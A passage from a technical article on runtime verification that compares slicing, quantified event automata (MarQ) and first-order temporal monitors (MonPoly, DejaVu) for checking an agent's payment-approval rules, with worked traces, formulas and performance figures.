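- **The approvers share the reading:** □∀p (pay(p) → ∀d (◆attach(d,p) → ∃m (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ◆read(m,d))))

This trace separates the last two readings: attach(invoice,7), attach(contract,7), read(ana,invoice), read(ben,contract), approve(ana,7), approve(ben,7), pay(7).

| Document | Ana read it | Ben read it |
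|---|---|---|
| invoice | yes | no |
| contract | no | yes |

Every document has a reader among the approvers, but no approver has read both documents, so nobody could have noticed that the invoice charges more than the contract allows. If Ana also reads the contract before the payment, the trace satisfies both rules.

The table has the same shape as the one for fresh approvals, with documents in place of moments. "Always" (□) is a "for all" over positions, so moving ∃m across a □ can change the meaning, just as moving it across a ∀d can.

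The two rules differ in what a monitor can report about a violation. A violation of the shared-reading rule is pay(p) ∧ ◆attach(d,p) ∧ ¬∃m (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ◆read(m,d)). Because d is free, the monitor can report which document no approver read. For the rule that one approver reads everything, only p is free, so the monitor can report only the payment. In the trace above, no single document explains the violation, because Ana missed one and Ben missed the other.

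The shared-reading rule also allows the agent to make a payment without any approval if the payment has no documents, because "for every document" is then automatically true. A company that wants this rule needs the short payment rule as well.

The strictest meaning, that each approver reads everything, takes the least computation to check. It is violated when approve(m,p) ∧ ◆attach(d,p) ∧ ¬◆read(m,d) holds. Real events supply the values of m, p and d, so plain slicing is enough. This version too needs a companion rule requiring at least one approver.

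Putting quantifiers in the wrong order can make a rule so weak that almost any trace satisfies it. Barringer and colleagues give an election rule that requires voters to rank all of their own party's candidates. Its quantifiers are "for every voter, there exists a party such that for every candidate". In their example trace, Tom belongs to the red party and has ranked one of its two candidates, so the rule fails until he ranks the other.

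Putting the party last gives the rule "for every voter and every candidate, there exists a party", which lets the party depend on the candidate. Suppose Tom belongs to both the red and the blue party, Jim stands only for the reds, and Don stands only for the blues. For Jim, the blue party is a witness, because Tom is a member and doesn't have to rank Jim, who is not one of its candidates. For Don, the red party is a witness for the same reason. The reordered rule therefore accepts the trace even if Tom ranks nobody.

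Empty domains also cause trouble when the prefix starts with "for all". Consider an automaton with the prefix ∀p∃m∀d for the rule that one approver reads everything, and the trace approve(ana,8), pay(8), pay(7), in which nobody attaches or reads a document. For payment 7, the monitor tries Ana as m and has no documents to check, so it accepts without looking for an approval of that payment. Checking the short payment rule separately again solves the problem.

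### Choosing a method

All these tests assume a fixed number of variables. Reger and Rydeheard mention a rule, inspired by the order in which programs take locks, that trace slicing can't express because it depends on whether one thing is reachable from another through a chain of any length. The same problem arises in authorization if people may pass on their right to approve. An approver's right may then come from the owner through one intermediary or through twenty, and any fixed list of quantifiers covers chains only up to a fixed length. Such a rule needs recursive definitions, which Basin and colleagues report that two of their monitors, VeriMon and StaticMon, support.

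The table lists the weakest adequate method for each case. Where that method is slicing, the other restrictions from the previous section still apply, including the limit of one list of variables per event name.

| What breaks the rule | Test | Weakest adequate method |
|---|---|---|
| Some values go through a forbidden pattern | No "there exists" remains under a negation | Slicing |
| Nobody did one particular thing | ∃m moves inwards to a single event | Drop m from that event, then slice |
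| Nobody met several conditions at once | m joins events, and each p needs a witness only once or its first witness stays valid | Prefix quantifiers ∀p∃m in a quantified event automaton |
| At some moment, nobody met the conditions | m joins events, the same payee recurs, and a witness can expire | Embedded ∃m in first-order temporal logic, or unique payment numbers and a prefix |
| No single person covered every document | One witness must serve for all documents | As in the two rows above, with ∃m before ∀d |
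| Some document had no reader among the approvers | Each document may have its own witness | As in the same two rows, with ∀d before ∃m |
| No chain of any length leads to the approver | The number of variables has no limit | Recursive definitions |

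## Checking the rule with quantified event automata

The full payment rule needs the prefix "for every payment p, there exists a person m", but slicing supports only "for all". Barringer and colleagues' quantified event automata (QEA) support both quantifiers. A QEA consists of an event automaton that describes correct behaviour for one choice of values, preceded by a list of quantifiers that determines which choices have to pass.

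### Event automata and the quantifiers in front

An event automaton is a finite state machine that reads events together with their data. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition for taking it, and an assignment, which changes stored values. The automaton accepts a trace if it can end in a final state. If no transition fits an event, the automaton stays in its current state, so the rule writer can leave out transitions for events that make no difference there.

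The auction rule requires each bid on an item to be higher than the last. Slicing failed on this rule because it fixes the amount as well as the item. The event automaton for bids on a hat has three states. The first bid, bid(hat,max), leads from the first state to the second and stores the amount as max. On each later bid, bid(hat,new), the automaton stays in the second state and assigns max := new if new > max. If new ≤ max, it moves to the third state, which is not final and has no exit. On bids of 1, 10 and 5, max becomes 1 and then 10, and the last bid leads to the third state.

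Here max and new are free variables. No quantifier fixes them, and their values can change as the trace goes on. To cover every item, the rule writer replaces "hat" with the variable item and puts ∀item in front. Each item then has its own copy of the automaton with its own max.

A QEA consists of such a quantifier list and an event automaton E. Its quantified variables range over their derived domains, the values they take in the trace. For a binding θ, let E(θ) be the automaton with the values from θ filled in. The projection of the trace for θ keeps only the events that E(θ) can read. Acceptance then works through the quantifier list from left to right:

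- **∀x:** the trace passes under θ if it passes under θ extended with x = d, for every d in the derived domain of x.
- **∃x:** the trace passes under θ if it passes under θ extended with x = d, for at least one such d.
- **No quantifiers left:** the trace passes under θ if E(θ) accepts its projection.

Slicing compares each event only with the binding, while projection also compares it with the automaton's events. The same event name can therefore appear with different variables, such as start(x) and start(y) in the rule about talking philosophers. Quantifiers can have guards too, so a rule that two different people must approve each payment could begin ∀p ∃m ∃n, with the guard n ≠ m on the last quantifier.

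Rules without a witness are simple to check. *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (2019) uses a two-state automaton with the single quantifier ∀i to check that an event e₁(i) comes before e₂(i). The payment rule has this form if approvals don't include names.

### An automaton for the payment rule

For the full rule, the quantifier list is ∀p∃m, and the automaton follows one person and one payment. It needs four states:

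- **idle:** m doesn't have the right to approve and hasn't validly approved p. The automaton starts here.
- **entitled:** m has the right but hasn't validly approved p.
- **approved:** m approved p while holding the right.
- **failed:** the agent paid p before m had validly approved it.

Every state except "failed" is final.

| State | grant(m) | revoke(m) | approve(m,p) | pay(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
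| idle | entitled | idle | idle | failed |
| entitled | entitled | idle | approved | failed |
| approved | approved | approved | approved | approved |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

If the automaton reaches "failed", m can't be the witness for this payment, but m hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. In the trace grant(ana), grant(ben), approve(ana,7), pay(7), the automaton for Ben and payment 7 ends in "failed", but the one for Ana ends in "approved". One success is enough for ∃m, so the QEA accepts the trace. JavaMOP in full-binding mode raises a false alarm on it, as described earlier.

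The QEA also rejects traces in which the right and the approval belong to different people. In grant(ben), approve(ana,7), pay(7), Ana's approval has no effect because her automaton is still idle. The payment then moves her automaton from idle to "failed" and Ben's from "entitled" to "failed". Payment 7 has no witness, so the QEA rejects the trace.

### Candidate Selection

Barringer and colleagues' main example, Candidate Selection, has one more quantifier. It is the election rule from the previous section, under which every voter must belong to some party and rank all of that party's candidates. Its quantifier list is ∀v∃p∀c, for voter, party and candidate.

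The automaton starts in a non-final state. The event member(v,p) moves it to a final state, where the voter has joined the party but doesn't yet have to rank c. If candidate(c,p) follows, the automaton moves to a non-final state, because the voter must now rank c. The event rank(v,c,r) then moves it to another final state. The position r is free because any ranking will do.

The example trace has seven events. Tom joins the red party and Ali joins the blue party. Jim and Flo then become candidates for the reds, and Don for the blues. Finally, Tom ranks Jim first and Ali ranks Don first. Two voters, two parties and three candidates make 12 bindings, and the automaton accepts five of them.

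| Voter and party | Jim | Flo | Don |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, red | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Tom, blue | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Ali, red | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Ali, blue | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Don isn't a red candidate, so Tom doesn't have to rank him and that binding passes. A voter satisfies the rule if at least one of their rows contains only acceptances. Ali has such a row, but Tom doesn't because he hasn't ranked Flo, so the QEA rejects the trace. If rank(tom,flo,2) arrives, Tom's first row will contain only acceptances and the QEA will accept.

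This automaton is written for traces in which voters join before parties name their candidates. In the trace candidate(jim,red), member(tom,red), the first event matches no transition, and the second leads to a final state, so the QEA accepts although Tom has ranked nobody. If the events can arrive in either order, the automaton needs more states. This mistake is easy to make because the automaton silently ignores events that have no transition.

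### Processing one event at a time

The definition of acceptance requires two passes over the trace, one to collect the domains and one to run the automata. A monitor that checks events as they occur has to combine these into one pass. Like Roşu and Chen's algorithm, it keeps a table that maps bindings to automaton states. The table includes partial bindings, which give values to only some of the quantified variables.

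The next table shows the payment monitor running on the events grant(ana), grant(ben), approve(ana,7), pay(7), pay(8). It follows Reger and Rydeheard's version of the construction, from their work on rule systems. Each column shows the states after one event, and a dash means the entry doesn't exist yet.

| Binding | grant(ana) | grant(ben) | approve(ana,7) | pay(7) | pay(8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
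| empty | idle | idle | idle | idle | idle |
| ana | entitled | entitled | entitled | entitled | entitled |
| ben | – | entitled | entitled | entitled | entitled |
| 7 | – | – | idle | failed | failed |
| ana, 7 | – | – | approved | approved | approved |
| ben, 7 | – | – | entitled | failed | failed |
| 8 | – | – | – | – | failed |
| ana, 8 | – | – | – | – | failed |
| ben, 8 | – | – | – | – | failed |

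When approve(ana,7) arrives, the monitor combines p = 7 with each person already in the table. As in slicing, the principle of maximality applies, so each new entry starts in the state of the largest existing binding it contains. The entry for Ana and 7 starts in Ana's state, "entitled", and the approval moves it to "approved". If it had started in the state of the empty binding, "idle", the approval would have had no effect and payment 7 would later have looked unapproved.

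Partial bindings exist only to supply these starting states. The entry that binds only payment 7 ends in "failed", which causes a false alarm in JavaMOP's default mode. A QEA monitor avoids this because it computes its verdict only from complete bindings. Ana is a witness for payment 7, but payment 8 has no witness, so the monitor rejects the trace.

With P payments and M people, the table can reach (P + 1)(M + 1) entries, so 1,000 payments and 50 people can produce 50,000 complete bindings and 1,051 partial ones. In general, the number of complete bindings can reach the product of the quantified variables' domain sizes. The general construction keeps all these entries, although the payment rule doesn't need them all. Once one person's automaton has reached "approved" for payment 7, that payment can never violate the rule, and a specialised monitor could replace all its entries with a single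 mark.

Events that don't refer to a payment are also slow to process, since the monitor may have to update an entry for every payment so far when it sees grant(ana). *Runtime monitoring for concurrent systems*, by Yamagata, Artho and colleagues, includes a benchmark with a similar event. In its simulated system of processes and open files, the event that starts a new process doesn't refer to a specific file, so it applies to all of them. Over 300,000 events, the QEA tool's running time grew roughly with the square of the trace length. The researchers' own tool, based on a different formalism, showed the same growth and took slightly more than twice as long.

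### Why an unapproved payment is only a "weak" failure

A monitor that runs alongside an agent should distinguish a verdict that may still change from one that can't. Barringer and colleagues therefore use four verdicts: strong success, weak success, weak failure and strong failure. A strong verdict holds however the trace continues.

They first classify the automaton's states. A final state is strongly successful if it leads only to final states, and a non-final state is strongly failing if it leads to no final state. In the payment automaton, "approved" is strongly successful and "failed" is strongly failing. The quantifiers then limit which verdicts the monitor may give:

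- If all quantifiers are "for all", one binding in a strongly failing state gives a strong failure.
- If all quantifiers are "there exists", one binding in a strongly successful state gives a strong success.
- In every other case, including any mixture of the two quantifiers, the verdict is weak.

Candidate Selection shows why the last restriction exists. Ali satisfies the rule now, but the blue party could name another candidate whom Ali hasn't ranked. Tom breaks it, but he could join a green party that has no candidates. A satisfied rule can therefore fail when a "for all" variable gets new values, and a broken rule can become satisfied when a "there exists" variable does.

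The restriction is unnecessarily strict for the payment rule. After pay(8) in the trace above, Ana and Ben have both failed as witnesses for payment 8. Suppose that Cleo now receives the right to approve. The monitor creates an entry for Cleo and payment 8 from the entry for payment 8 alone, which is already in "failed", so Cleo's approval would come too late. The same is true of any other approver, so no later event can repair the violation. The published check still reports only a weak failure because the quantifiers are mixed.

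A weak failure can also be the false alarm from the previous section, where a rule fails after invoice(7) because no person has appeared yet. The derived domain of m is then empty, so ∃m is false whatever state the automaton is in.

Two changes would deal with these problems. The monitor could use the partial entry for the payment. If that entry and the entries for all known people are strongly failing, every future person will also start from a strongly failing state, so the monitor can safely report a strong failure. After invoice(7), the partial entry hasn't failed, so this test wouldn't raise an alarm.

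The other change doesn't alter the monitor. It starts every trace with revoke(nobody), where "nobody" is a made-up person who never receives the right, so the domain of m is never empty. The automaton for "nobody" stays idle until the agent pays, and the payment makes it fail, so "nobody" can't serve as a witness for a payment.

A company also has to check which verdicts trigger an alarm. MarQ, the main tool for QEA, distinguishes weak verdicts from strong ones. The sample code in its README, *QEA*, reacts only when the verdict equals "FAILURE". For a rule with mixed quantifiers, the code must also check for weak failures, or an unapproved payment may not trigger an alarm.

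### Using free variables instead of "there exists"

Because each quantified variable multiplies the size of the table, *MARQ*, by Reger, Cuenca Cruz and Rydeheard, advises rule writers to remove quantifiers where they can. In one example, every publisher p who sends messages to subscribers must get at least one reply. The first version of the rule has the quantifiers ∀p∃s and the events send(p,s) and reply(s,p). The second drops ∃s and leaves s free, which reduced the running time on a trace of 200,000 events from 355 to 37 milliseconds.

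The stated reason for calling the two versions equivalent is that any subscriber who makes the first accept also makes the second accept, but this proves only one direction of the equivalence. A free variable takes a new value whenever an event matches, so the second version also accepts a publisher who writes to one subscriber and hears back from another. Here s is a joining variable, and dropping its quantifier is safe only if subscribers never reply to publishers who haven't written to them.

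The payment rule has no such assurance. If m is just a free variable, the automaton accepts grant(ben), approve(ana,7), pay(7), because approve(m,p) overwrites Ben's name with Ana's. A guard can prevent this by comparing the approver with a stored name. But a variable stores only one name, so after grant(ana), grant(ben) the automaton can recognise only one of the two people.

When payments are numbered, branching can replace the quantifier ∃m. If two transitions fit an event, an event automaton may follow both, and it accepts if any branch ends in a final state. At each grant, one branch can ignore the person while another stores the name and waits for that person's approval. Branching also avoids the problem of an empty domain, since the first branch exists before any person appears. The monitor still has to store a branch for each possible approver of each payment.

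It doesn't help with an embedded quantifier, where the same payee recurs and each payment may have a different witness. Suppose the automaton has k free variables, each holding one name, and its guards only compare names for equality. Suppose also that k + 1 people receive the right to approve, and each in turn approves one payment to Acme, which the agent then makes. Every payment is valid, so some branch must accept. After the grants, that branch is missing at least one of the names, say Eva's. Now replace Eva in the rest of the trace with Tim, who never received the right. The branch has stored neither name, so it behaves exactly as before and accepts a payment that only Tim approved. This works for any k, so no fixed number of free variables is enough.

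A free variable that holds a set removes the limit. Let R be the set of people who currently have the right to approve, empty at the start, and quantify only over the payee v:

- grant(m) adds m to R, and revoke(m) removes m from it.
- approve(m,v) leads from "no fresh approval" to "fresh approval" if m is in R.
- pay(v) leads from "fresh approval" back to "no fresh approval". If there is no fresh approval, it leads to failure.

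This automaton checks the embedded rule correctly without a quantifier for m because the monitor can decide whether an approval is valid as soon as it arrives and doesn't need the approver's name afterwards. Yamagata and colleagues point out that rich data structures such as sets let a QEA express anything a computer can check, but that such a QEA differs little from a monitor written by hand. For this rule, using a set makes the automaton only slightly less clear, since there are only three states and the set has an obvious meaning.

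### What MarQ can do quickly

MarQ indexes the table to avoid searching all of it. When it creates a binding, it fills the binding's values into the automaton's events and records which binding each partly filled event belongs to. When an event arrives, MarQ can then look up the entries it affects directly. MarQ also skips or deletes some bindings that can't influence the verdict, for example when the Java program has discarded the object that a binding refers to.

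The largest measured speedup comes from monitors tailored to simple kinds of rule. Reger and colleagues tested a rule about requesting, granting and cancelling resources on a trace of a million events with 5,000 resources. The plain step-by-step algorithm took 96 seconds. Indexing directly on the resource cut this to 0.202 seconds, and removing support for branching and free variables, which the rule doesn't use, cut it further to 0.106 seconds.

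All these tailored monitors assume a single quantified variable, so they can't check the ∀p∃m version of the payment rule. The version with a set meets that condition because it quantifies only over the payee, but it still needs support for free variables.

In the first international runtime verification competition, in 2014, MarQ scored 339 points in the track for recorded logs, ahead of 294 for MonPoly, the first-order temporal monitor. In the track for Java programs it beat JavaMOP by 396.51 to 396.45, which Reger and colleagues consider a tie. But they report running times on logs for only four rules, none of which combines "for all" with "there exists". Their only timing for such a combination is 355 milliseconds for the publisher rule on one trace, which doesn't show how running time grows with the number of possible witnesses.

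### Electronic exams

In *Monitoring Electronic Exams*, Kassem, Falcone and Lafourcade used MarQ to check nine rules on the logs of two real pharmacy exams at Université Joseph Fourier in Grenoble. One exam had 233 candidates and 40,875 events, and the other had 90 candidates and 4,641 events. Each check took less than 0.8 seconds per exam.

The monitors found faults in both exams. In the first, the system accepted a candidate's answer to the same question twice. In the second, at least one student could change an answer after the system had accepted it, and one candidate submitted an answer after the exam had ended. In both, candidates could work on a later question before the system had accepted their answer to the current one. The engineers who developed the exam software found QEA easier to understand than the other specification languages they were shown.

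Every quantifier in the study is a "for all". The rule closest to needing a witness says that if a candidate submits answers to a question, the system must accept exactly one of them. Kassem and colleagues quantify over candidates and questions and collect the submitted answers in a set. An accepted answer must belong to the set, and the automaton stays in a non-final state until the system accepts one. This technique, which the payment rule also uses with its set R, worked on real logs.

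They also found that the MarQ tool couldn't store sets of tuples, such as a candidate together with a question and an answer. It also didn't support global variables, which Kassem and colleagues had added to QEA so that all copies of an automaton could share data. For payments, without global variables, every payee's automaton would carry its own copy of R, and each grant or revocation would have to update every copy.

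### Translation into rules

Reger and Rydeheard translate QEA into rule systems. A rule system stores a set of facts, and its rules determine which facts an event adds or removes. The main difficulty is that a QEA monitor creates new bindings automatically, whereas a rule system needs a rule to create each one. The translation first labels every state with the variables that already have values there. It then adds transitions for events that introduce new values, renames free variables to prevent clashes, and turns each state into a rule.

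The translated rules can be slow because they create many bindings that never matter. For the rule about lists and iterators, checking a trace of 113,333 events took 175 seconds with the translated rules and 56 seconds with rules written by hand. Removing the redundant bindings cut the time for the translated rules to 53 seconds.

The translation covers only "for all", and Reger and Rydeheard write that they don't yet know how to extend it to "there exists" in general. The optimisation would also need care. A monitor can discard a binding that can no longer fail under "for all", but under "there exists" that binding may be the witness, so the monitor has to keep a record of its success.

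The payment rule is nevertheless easy to write directly as a rule system:

- grant(m) adds the fact Right(m), and revoke(m) removes it.
- approve(m,p) adds the fact Approved(p) if Right(m) is present.
- pay(p) is a violation if Approved(p) is absent.

Candidate Selection is much harder, because a party that is Tom's witness may stop being one when it names another candidate. Reger and Rydeheard mention a version that records all the facts and computes the answer only at an event marking the end of the trace. That version would suit an audit of a finished log, but it couldn't stop an agent during a run.

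The state of the software is another obstacle to using QEA. According to its README, which lists no releases, MarQ is still in development, and users have to build their automata in Java because there is no separate language for writing them. A tool catalogue, gitmoss.fyi's *QEA* (2025), describes the project as unmaintained and last updated in 2019. A company that adopts MarQ will probably have to maintain the code itself.

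## Checking the rule with first-order temporal monitors

A first-order temporal monitor evaluates the payment rule directly as a formula, so the rule writer doesn't have to build an automaton or put all the quantifiers at the front. MonPoly, a tool from ETH Zurich, does this for metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). This logic has the quantifiers and temporal operators used so far, and "metric" means that each temporal operator can have a time limit. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) traces the tool's algorithm to one that Jan Chomicki published in 1995 for checking constraints on databases that change over time.

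### One table for each subformula

MonPoly works on the violation form of a rule. For the full payment rule, this is

pay(p) ∧ ¬∃m ◆(approve(m,p) ∧ (¬revoke(m) S grant(m)))

Basin and colleagues treat such a formula as a tree with events as its leaves. At each time point, the monitor computes a table for every subformula, starting from the leaves. A table has one column for each free variable and one row for each choice of values that makes the subformula true at that moment. Each logical symbol corresponds to an operation on tables:

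| Formula | What the monitor does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| approve(m,p) | lists the approvals at this time point | none |
| α ∧ β | joins the tables by combining rows that agree on all shared variables | none |
| α ∧ ¬β | removes the rows of α that match a row of β | β has no variable that α lacks |
| α ∨ β | merges the tables | α and β have the same variables |
| ∃m α | deletes the column m, then any duplicate rows | none |
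| ∀d α | replaces the formula with ¬∃d ¬α | the new formula meets the other conditions |
| (¬α) S β | removes the rows of α from the previous table, then adds the rows of β | α has no variable that β lacks |

"Since" depends on the past, so the monitor keeps its table from one time point to the next. Write Rᵢ for the set of people who have the right to approve at time point i. The update is then

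Rᵢ = (Rᵢ₋₁ \ revokeᵢ) ∪ grantᵢ

where \ removes the people who lose the right at i and ∪ adds those who gain it. The automaton with a set variable in the previous section kept the same set, but there the rule writer had to program every update. The table for ◆ works in the same way, except that nothing removes rows from it.

If the log puts a grant and a revocation for the same person at one time point, that person has the right under the formula, even if the revocation came last. Basin and colleagues exclude such logs by assumption and write the assumption as a formula, which here would be □∀m ¬(grant(m) ∧ revoke(m)). A company can monitor this formula alongside the payment rule.

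### The payment rule on a dated log

The next log covers six days and involves two approvers, Ann and Bob. In MonPoly's format, each line starts with a time stamp, and events on the same line share a time point:

```
@0 grant (ann)
@1 grant (bob)
@2 approve (ann,7)
@3 revoke (bob)
@4 approve (bob,8)
@5 pay (7) (8)
```

MonPoly also needs a signature file, which lists each event with the types of its values, such as approve(string,int), and a file with the formula:

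```
pay(p) AND NOT EXISTS m. ONCE
  (approve(m,p) AND (NOT revoke(m) SINCE grant(m)))
```

Below, "valid approvals" stands for the part in brackets after ◆. A dash means that the table is empty.

| Day | Has the right (m) | Valid approvals today (m,p) | ◆ valid approvals (m,p) | After ∃m (p) | pay(p) | Violations (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ann | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | ann, bob | – | – | – | – | – |
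| 2 | ann, bob | (ann,7) | (ann,7) | 7 | – | – |
| 3 | ann | – | (ann,7) | 7 | – | – |
| 4 | ann | – | (ann,7) | 7 | – | – |
| 5 | ann | – | (ann,7) | 7 | 7, 8 | 8 |

On day 2, the join combines Ann's approval with her row in the table of people who have the right. On day 4, Bob's approval has no matching row because he lost the right on day 3, so the join is empty and payment 8 never enters the ◆ table. On day 5, ∃m drops the name from the pair (ann,7), leaving 7. The "and not" then removes 7 from the payments and leaves 8, which MonPoly prints with the time stamp and the time point.

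This alarm is final because the formula refers only to the past, and no later event can supply the missing approval. The published procedure for quantified event automata reports the same breach only as a weak failure.

The ◆ table doesn't need to store names. Moving ∃m inside the ◆, as in ◆∃m (approve(m,p) ∧ …), doesn't change the meaning, and the monitor then stores only the payment, 7, instead of (ann,7). If five people approve the same payment, the monitor stores one row instead of five. Basin and colleagues recommend this kind of simplification because it makes the intermediate tables smaller.

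### Time limits

In MFOTL, a temporal operator can carry an interval I. The formula φ S_I ψ means the same as φ S ψ, except that the time elapsed since ψ held must lie in I. The formula ◆[0,2] φ therefore means that φ held at some point in the last two days.

With ◆[0,2] in place of ◆, the monitor stores the row (ann,7) together with day 2. On day 5 the approval is three days old, so the monitor deletes the row and reports both payments. With ◆[0,3], it reports only payment 8.

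The position of the limit determines which event it restricts. In ¬revoke(m) S[0,30] grant(m), the limit applies to the grant, so a right to approve lapses after 30 days unless somebody renews it. This formula doesn't limit the age of the approval.

How much the monitor must store depends on the rule's time interval. If the rule sets only a maximum age, the monitor needs only the latest matching event, since that one expires last. If it sets only a minimum age, the monitor needs only the earliest. A rule with both limits may require it to store several events. For example, the bank rule requires an authorization between 2 and 20 days old. If employees authorize a transaction on days 0 and 19, only the first authorization counts on day 20 because the second is too recent. On day 21, the first is too old and only the second counts.

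A maximum age also saves memory, because the monitor can delete rows as they expire.

This deletion limits later changes to the rule. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026), in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, ask when a running monitor can switch to a new rule using only its stored state. They study temporal logic without data and monitors that keep a separate state for each subformula, as MonPoly does. In their example, a monitor can always switch from a 30-day to a 15-day deadline because its state already covers the longer period.

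A company can shorten the maximum age of approvals from 10 days to 5 while the monitor is running. If it instead lengthens the limit to 20 days, the monitor will already have deleted approvals between 10 and 20 days old. It may then raise false alarms for the next 10 days, unless the company replays the old log.

Time limits can also apply to later events. A company might accept an approval within two days after the payment, written ◇[0,2]. The operator ◇ means "eventually", and MonPoly rejects it without a time limit. MonPoly can't check a payment from day 5 until it reads an event with a time stamp later than day 7, so a gap in the log can delay the alarm. At the end of a finished log, MonPoly adds a time point with the largest possible time stamp so that it can check all remaining payments.

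### Publishing reports with a manager's approval

The earlier rule that a manager must have approved a report at most ten days before its publication combines a joining variable with a time limit. In full, it also requires the publisher to be an accountant. Basin and colleagues formalize it as

□∀a∀f (publish(a,f) → acc(a) ∧ ◆[0,10] ∃m (mgr(m,a) ∧ approve(m,f)))

Here acc(a) means that a is an accountant, and mgr(m,a) means that m is a's manager. Like the right to approve, both are "since" formulas over start and finish events. m must be a's manager at the time of approval, and a must be an accountant at the time of publication.

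The measurements, published in 2010, come from a Java prototype on a 1.4 GHz computer with 3 gigabytes of memory. The logs were random, with 20 managers, 20 accountants and 2,000 reports. The table gives long-run averages and includes the bank rule on authorizing large transactions for comparison. "Events in the window" is the number of events within the rule's time limit.

| Events in the window | 110 | 220 | 330 | 440 | 550 |
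|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report rule, milliseconds per step | 14.1 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| Report rule, rows stored | 672 | 1,267 | 1,857 | 2,442 | 3,024 |
| Bank rule, milliseconds per step | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| Bank rule, rows stored | 119 | 235 | 350 | 465 | 579 |

Both rules need a witness, but in the payment rule the witness appears in only one event. Basin and colleagues say the report rule takes more resources to monitor because each of its "since" formulas needs its own stored table. Another likely cause is that one approval can add several rows to a stored table. After ∃m removes the manager, the columns are the accountant and the report, so when a manager of ten accountants approves a report, the table gains ten rows. This doesn't happen with the payment rule, because anyone with the right to approve payments can approve any payment. The two rules were also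 run on different random data, so the results table doesn't isolate the effect of a joining variable on resource use.

For the report rule, 550 events in the window is about 50 a day, and 39 milliseconds per event is negligible at that rate. A busy payment system would produce far more events, and the time per step grows with the number of events.

The OCaml version of MonPoly that replaced the prototype has handled much larger logs. In a study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked access rules on 26 billion events logged over two years by about 35,000 computers. They cut the log into 10,000 slices, using a slicing method that keeps data and every possible witness, and ran MonPoly on 1,000 computers. Processing took 2 to 12 hours.

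### Formulas that would need infinite tables

The conditions in the table of operations keep every table finite. Suppose a rule writer leaves out ∃m and enters pay(p) ∧ ¬◆approve(m,p). For payment 7, this formula is true for every m who hasn't approved it. The domain of values in MFOTL is infinite, so the table would need infinitely many rows. The variable m appears in the negated part but not in pay(p), so MonPoly rejects the formula before reading any events and prints the subformula that caused the problem.

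A slicing monitor accepts the same mistake and gives wrong answers, as described earlier. MonPoly's check is safer, but it concerns only the size of the tables, not the meaning of the rule. An example in the MonPoly paper shows the difference. The policy in words is that a manager must approve any published report within six days. The paper formalizes it as

□∀r∀m (publish(r) → ◇[0,6] approve(m,r))

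which actually requires every possible m to approve. MonPoly can't monitor this formula, so the authors replace its negation by hand with publish(r) ∧ ¬◇[0,6] ∃m approve(m,r). They present the step as a rewriting, but the two formulas aren't equivalent. The new formula is the violation form of a different rule, with ∃m inside, which is the rule that they had described in words.

MonPoly rejected the faulty version only because m had no finite range. If the company's log listed its managers, a rule writer could add manager(m) to the violation form. All the tables would then be finite, and for each report MonPoly would list every manager who hadn't approved it.

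The check can also reject harmless formulas. A formula is harmless if its answers depend only on values in the log, but no algorithm can decide this for every formula, so MonPoly uses a stricter test based only on how the formula is written. This has affected other users. *A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) compares a new tool with MonPoly on only one of the paper's two properties, because MonPoly's restriction on negation ruled out the other.

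### Evaluating the document rule

The rule that one approver must have read every document attached to a payment needs such a rewriting. Its violation form is

pay(p) ∧ ¬∃m (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ∀d (◆attach(d,p) → ◆read(m,d)))

There is no table operation for ∀d, so the monitor uses a double negation. "Every attached document has been read by m" becomes "there is no attached document that m hasn't read":

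pay(p) ∧ ¬∃m (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ¬∃d (◆attach(d,p) ∧ ¬◆read(m,d)))

The innermost part still breaks a condition. The table for ◆attach(d,p) has no column for m, so the part after ∃d would list everybody who hasn't read some document, including people who have nothing to do with the company. But the rule concerns only approvers of p, and repeating ◆approve(m,p) inside restricts m to them:

pay(p) ∧ ¬∃m (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ¬∃d (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ◆attach(d,p) ∧ ¬◆read(m,d)))

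The repetition doesn't change the meaning, since the outer ◆approve(m,p) already has to hold. Every negated part now uses only variables that also appear in the part before it.

Suppose that payment 9 has an invoice and a contract attached. Ann has read the invoice, Bob has read the contract, both have approved the payment, and the agent makes it. The monitor computes these tables from the inside out:

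| Step | Table |
|---|---|
| Join approvers with attached documents (m,p,d) | (ann,9,invoice), (ann,9,contract), (bob,9,invoice), (bob,9,contract) |
| Remove the documents that each has read | (ann,9,contract), (bob,9,invoice) |
| Delete d, leaving approvers who missed something | (ann,9), (bob,9) |
| Remove them from the approvers | – |
| Delete m, leaving payments with a witness | – |
| Remove those from the payments | 9 |

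The monitor reports payment 9. If Ann also reads the contract first, only (bob,9,invoice) remains after the second step, so Ann is still a witness and the monitor reports nothing.

The formula also catches payments that nobody approved, even if they have no documents. The quantified event automaton with the prefix ∀p∃m∀d missed those without documents because it had no document to check, whereas this formula requires some m to satisfy ◆approve(m,p).

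The shared-reading rule, under which each document needs a reader among the approvers, meets the conditions as written. Its violation form contains ∃m (◆approve(m,p) ∧ ◆read(m,d)), and events supply values for all three variables. The resulting table is finite but can be large. If Ann has approved 1,000 payments and read 2,000 documents, this join produces two million rows for her alone, most of which pair a payment with an unrelated document. Joining the approvals with the attachments first, and then with the readings, avoids this.

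MonPoly rewrites some formulas, but its procedure is incomplete. Basin and colleagues describe a separate tool, MFOTL2RANF, that translates any MFOTL formula into a form with finite tables. The translation adds a variable that is 1 if the original formula has infinitely many answers. The tool doesn't yet support features such as sums and recursive definitions.

### DejaVu and infinite sets

DejaVu, by Klaus Havelund, Doron Peled and colleagues, avoids the problem by storing sets in a form that can also represent infinite sets. Its logic resembles MFOTL but has only past operators. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* presents a theory and a system for monitoring properties written in such a logic.

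DejaVu numbers the values of each variable in the order in which they appear and writes the numbers as bit strings. With two bits per variable, Ann gets the code 00 and Bob gets 01 in the dated log, while payment 7 gets 00 and payment 8 gets 01. DejaVu reserves the code 11 to represent all values that haven't appeared yet.

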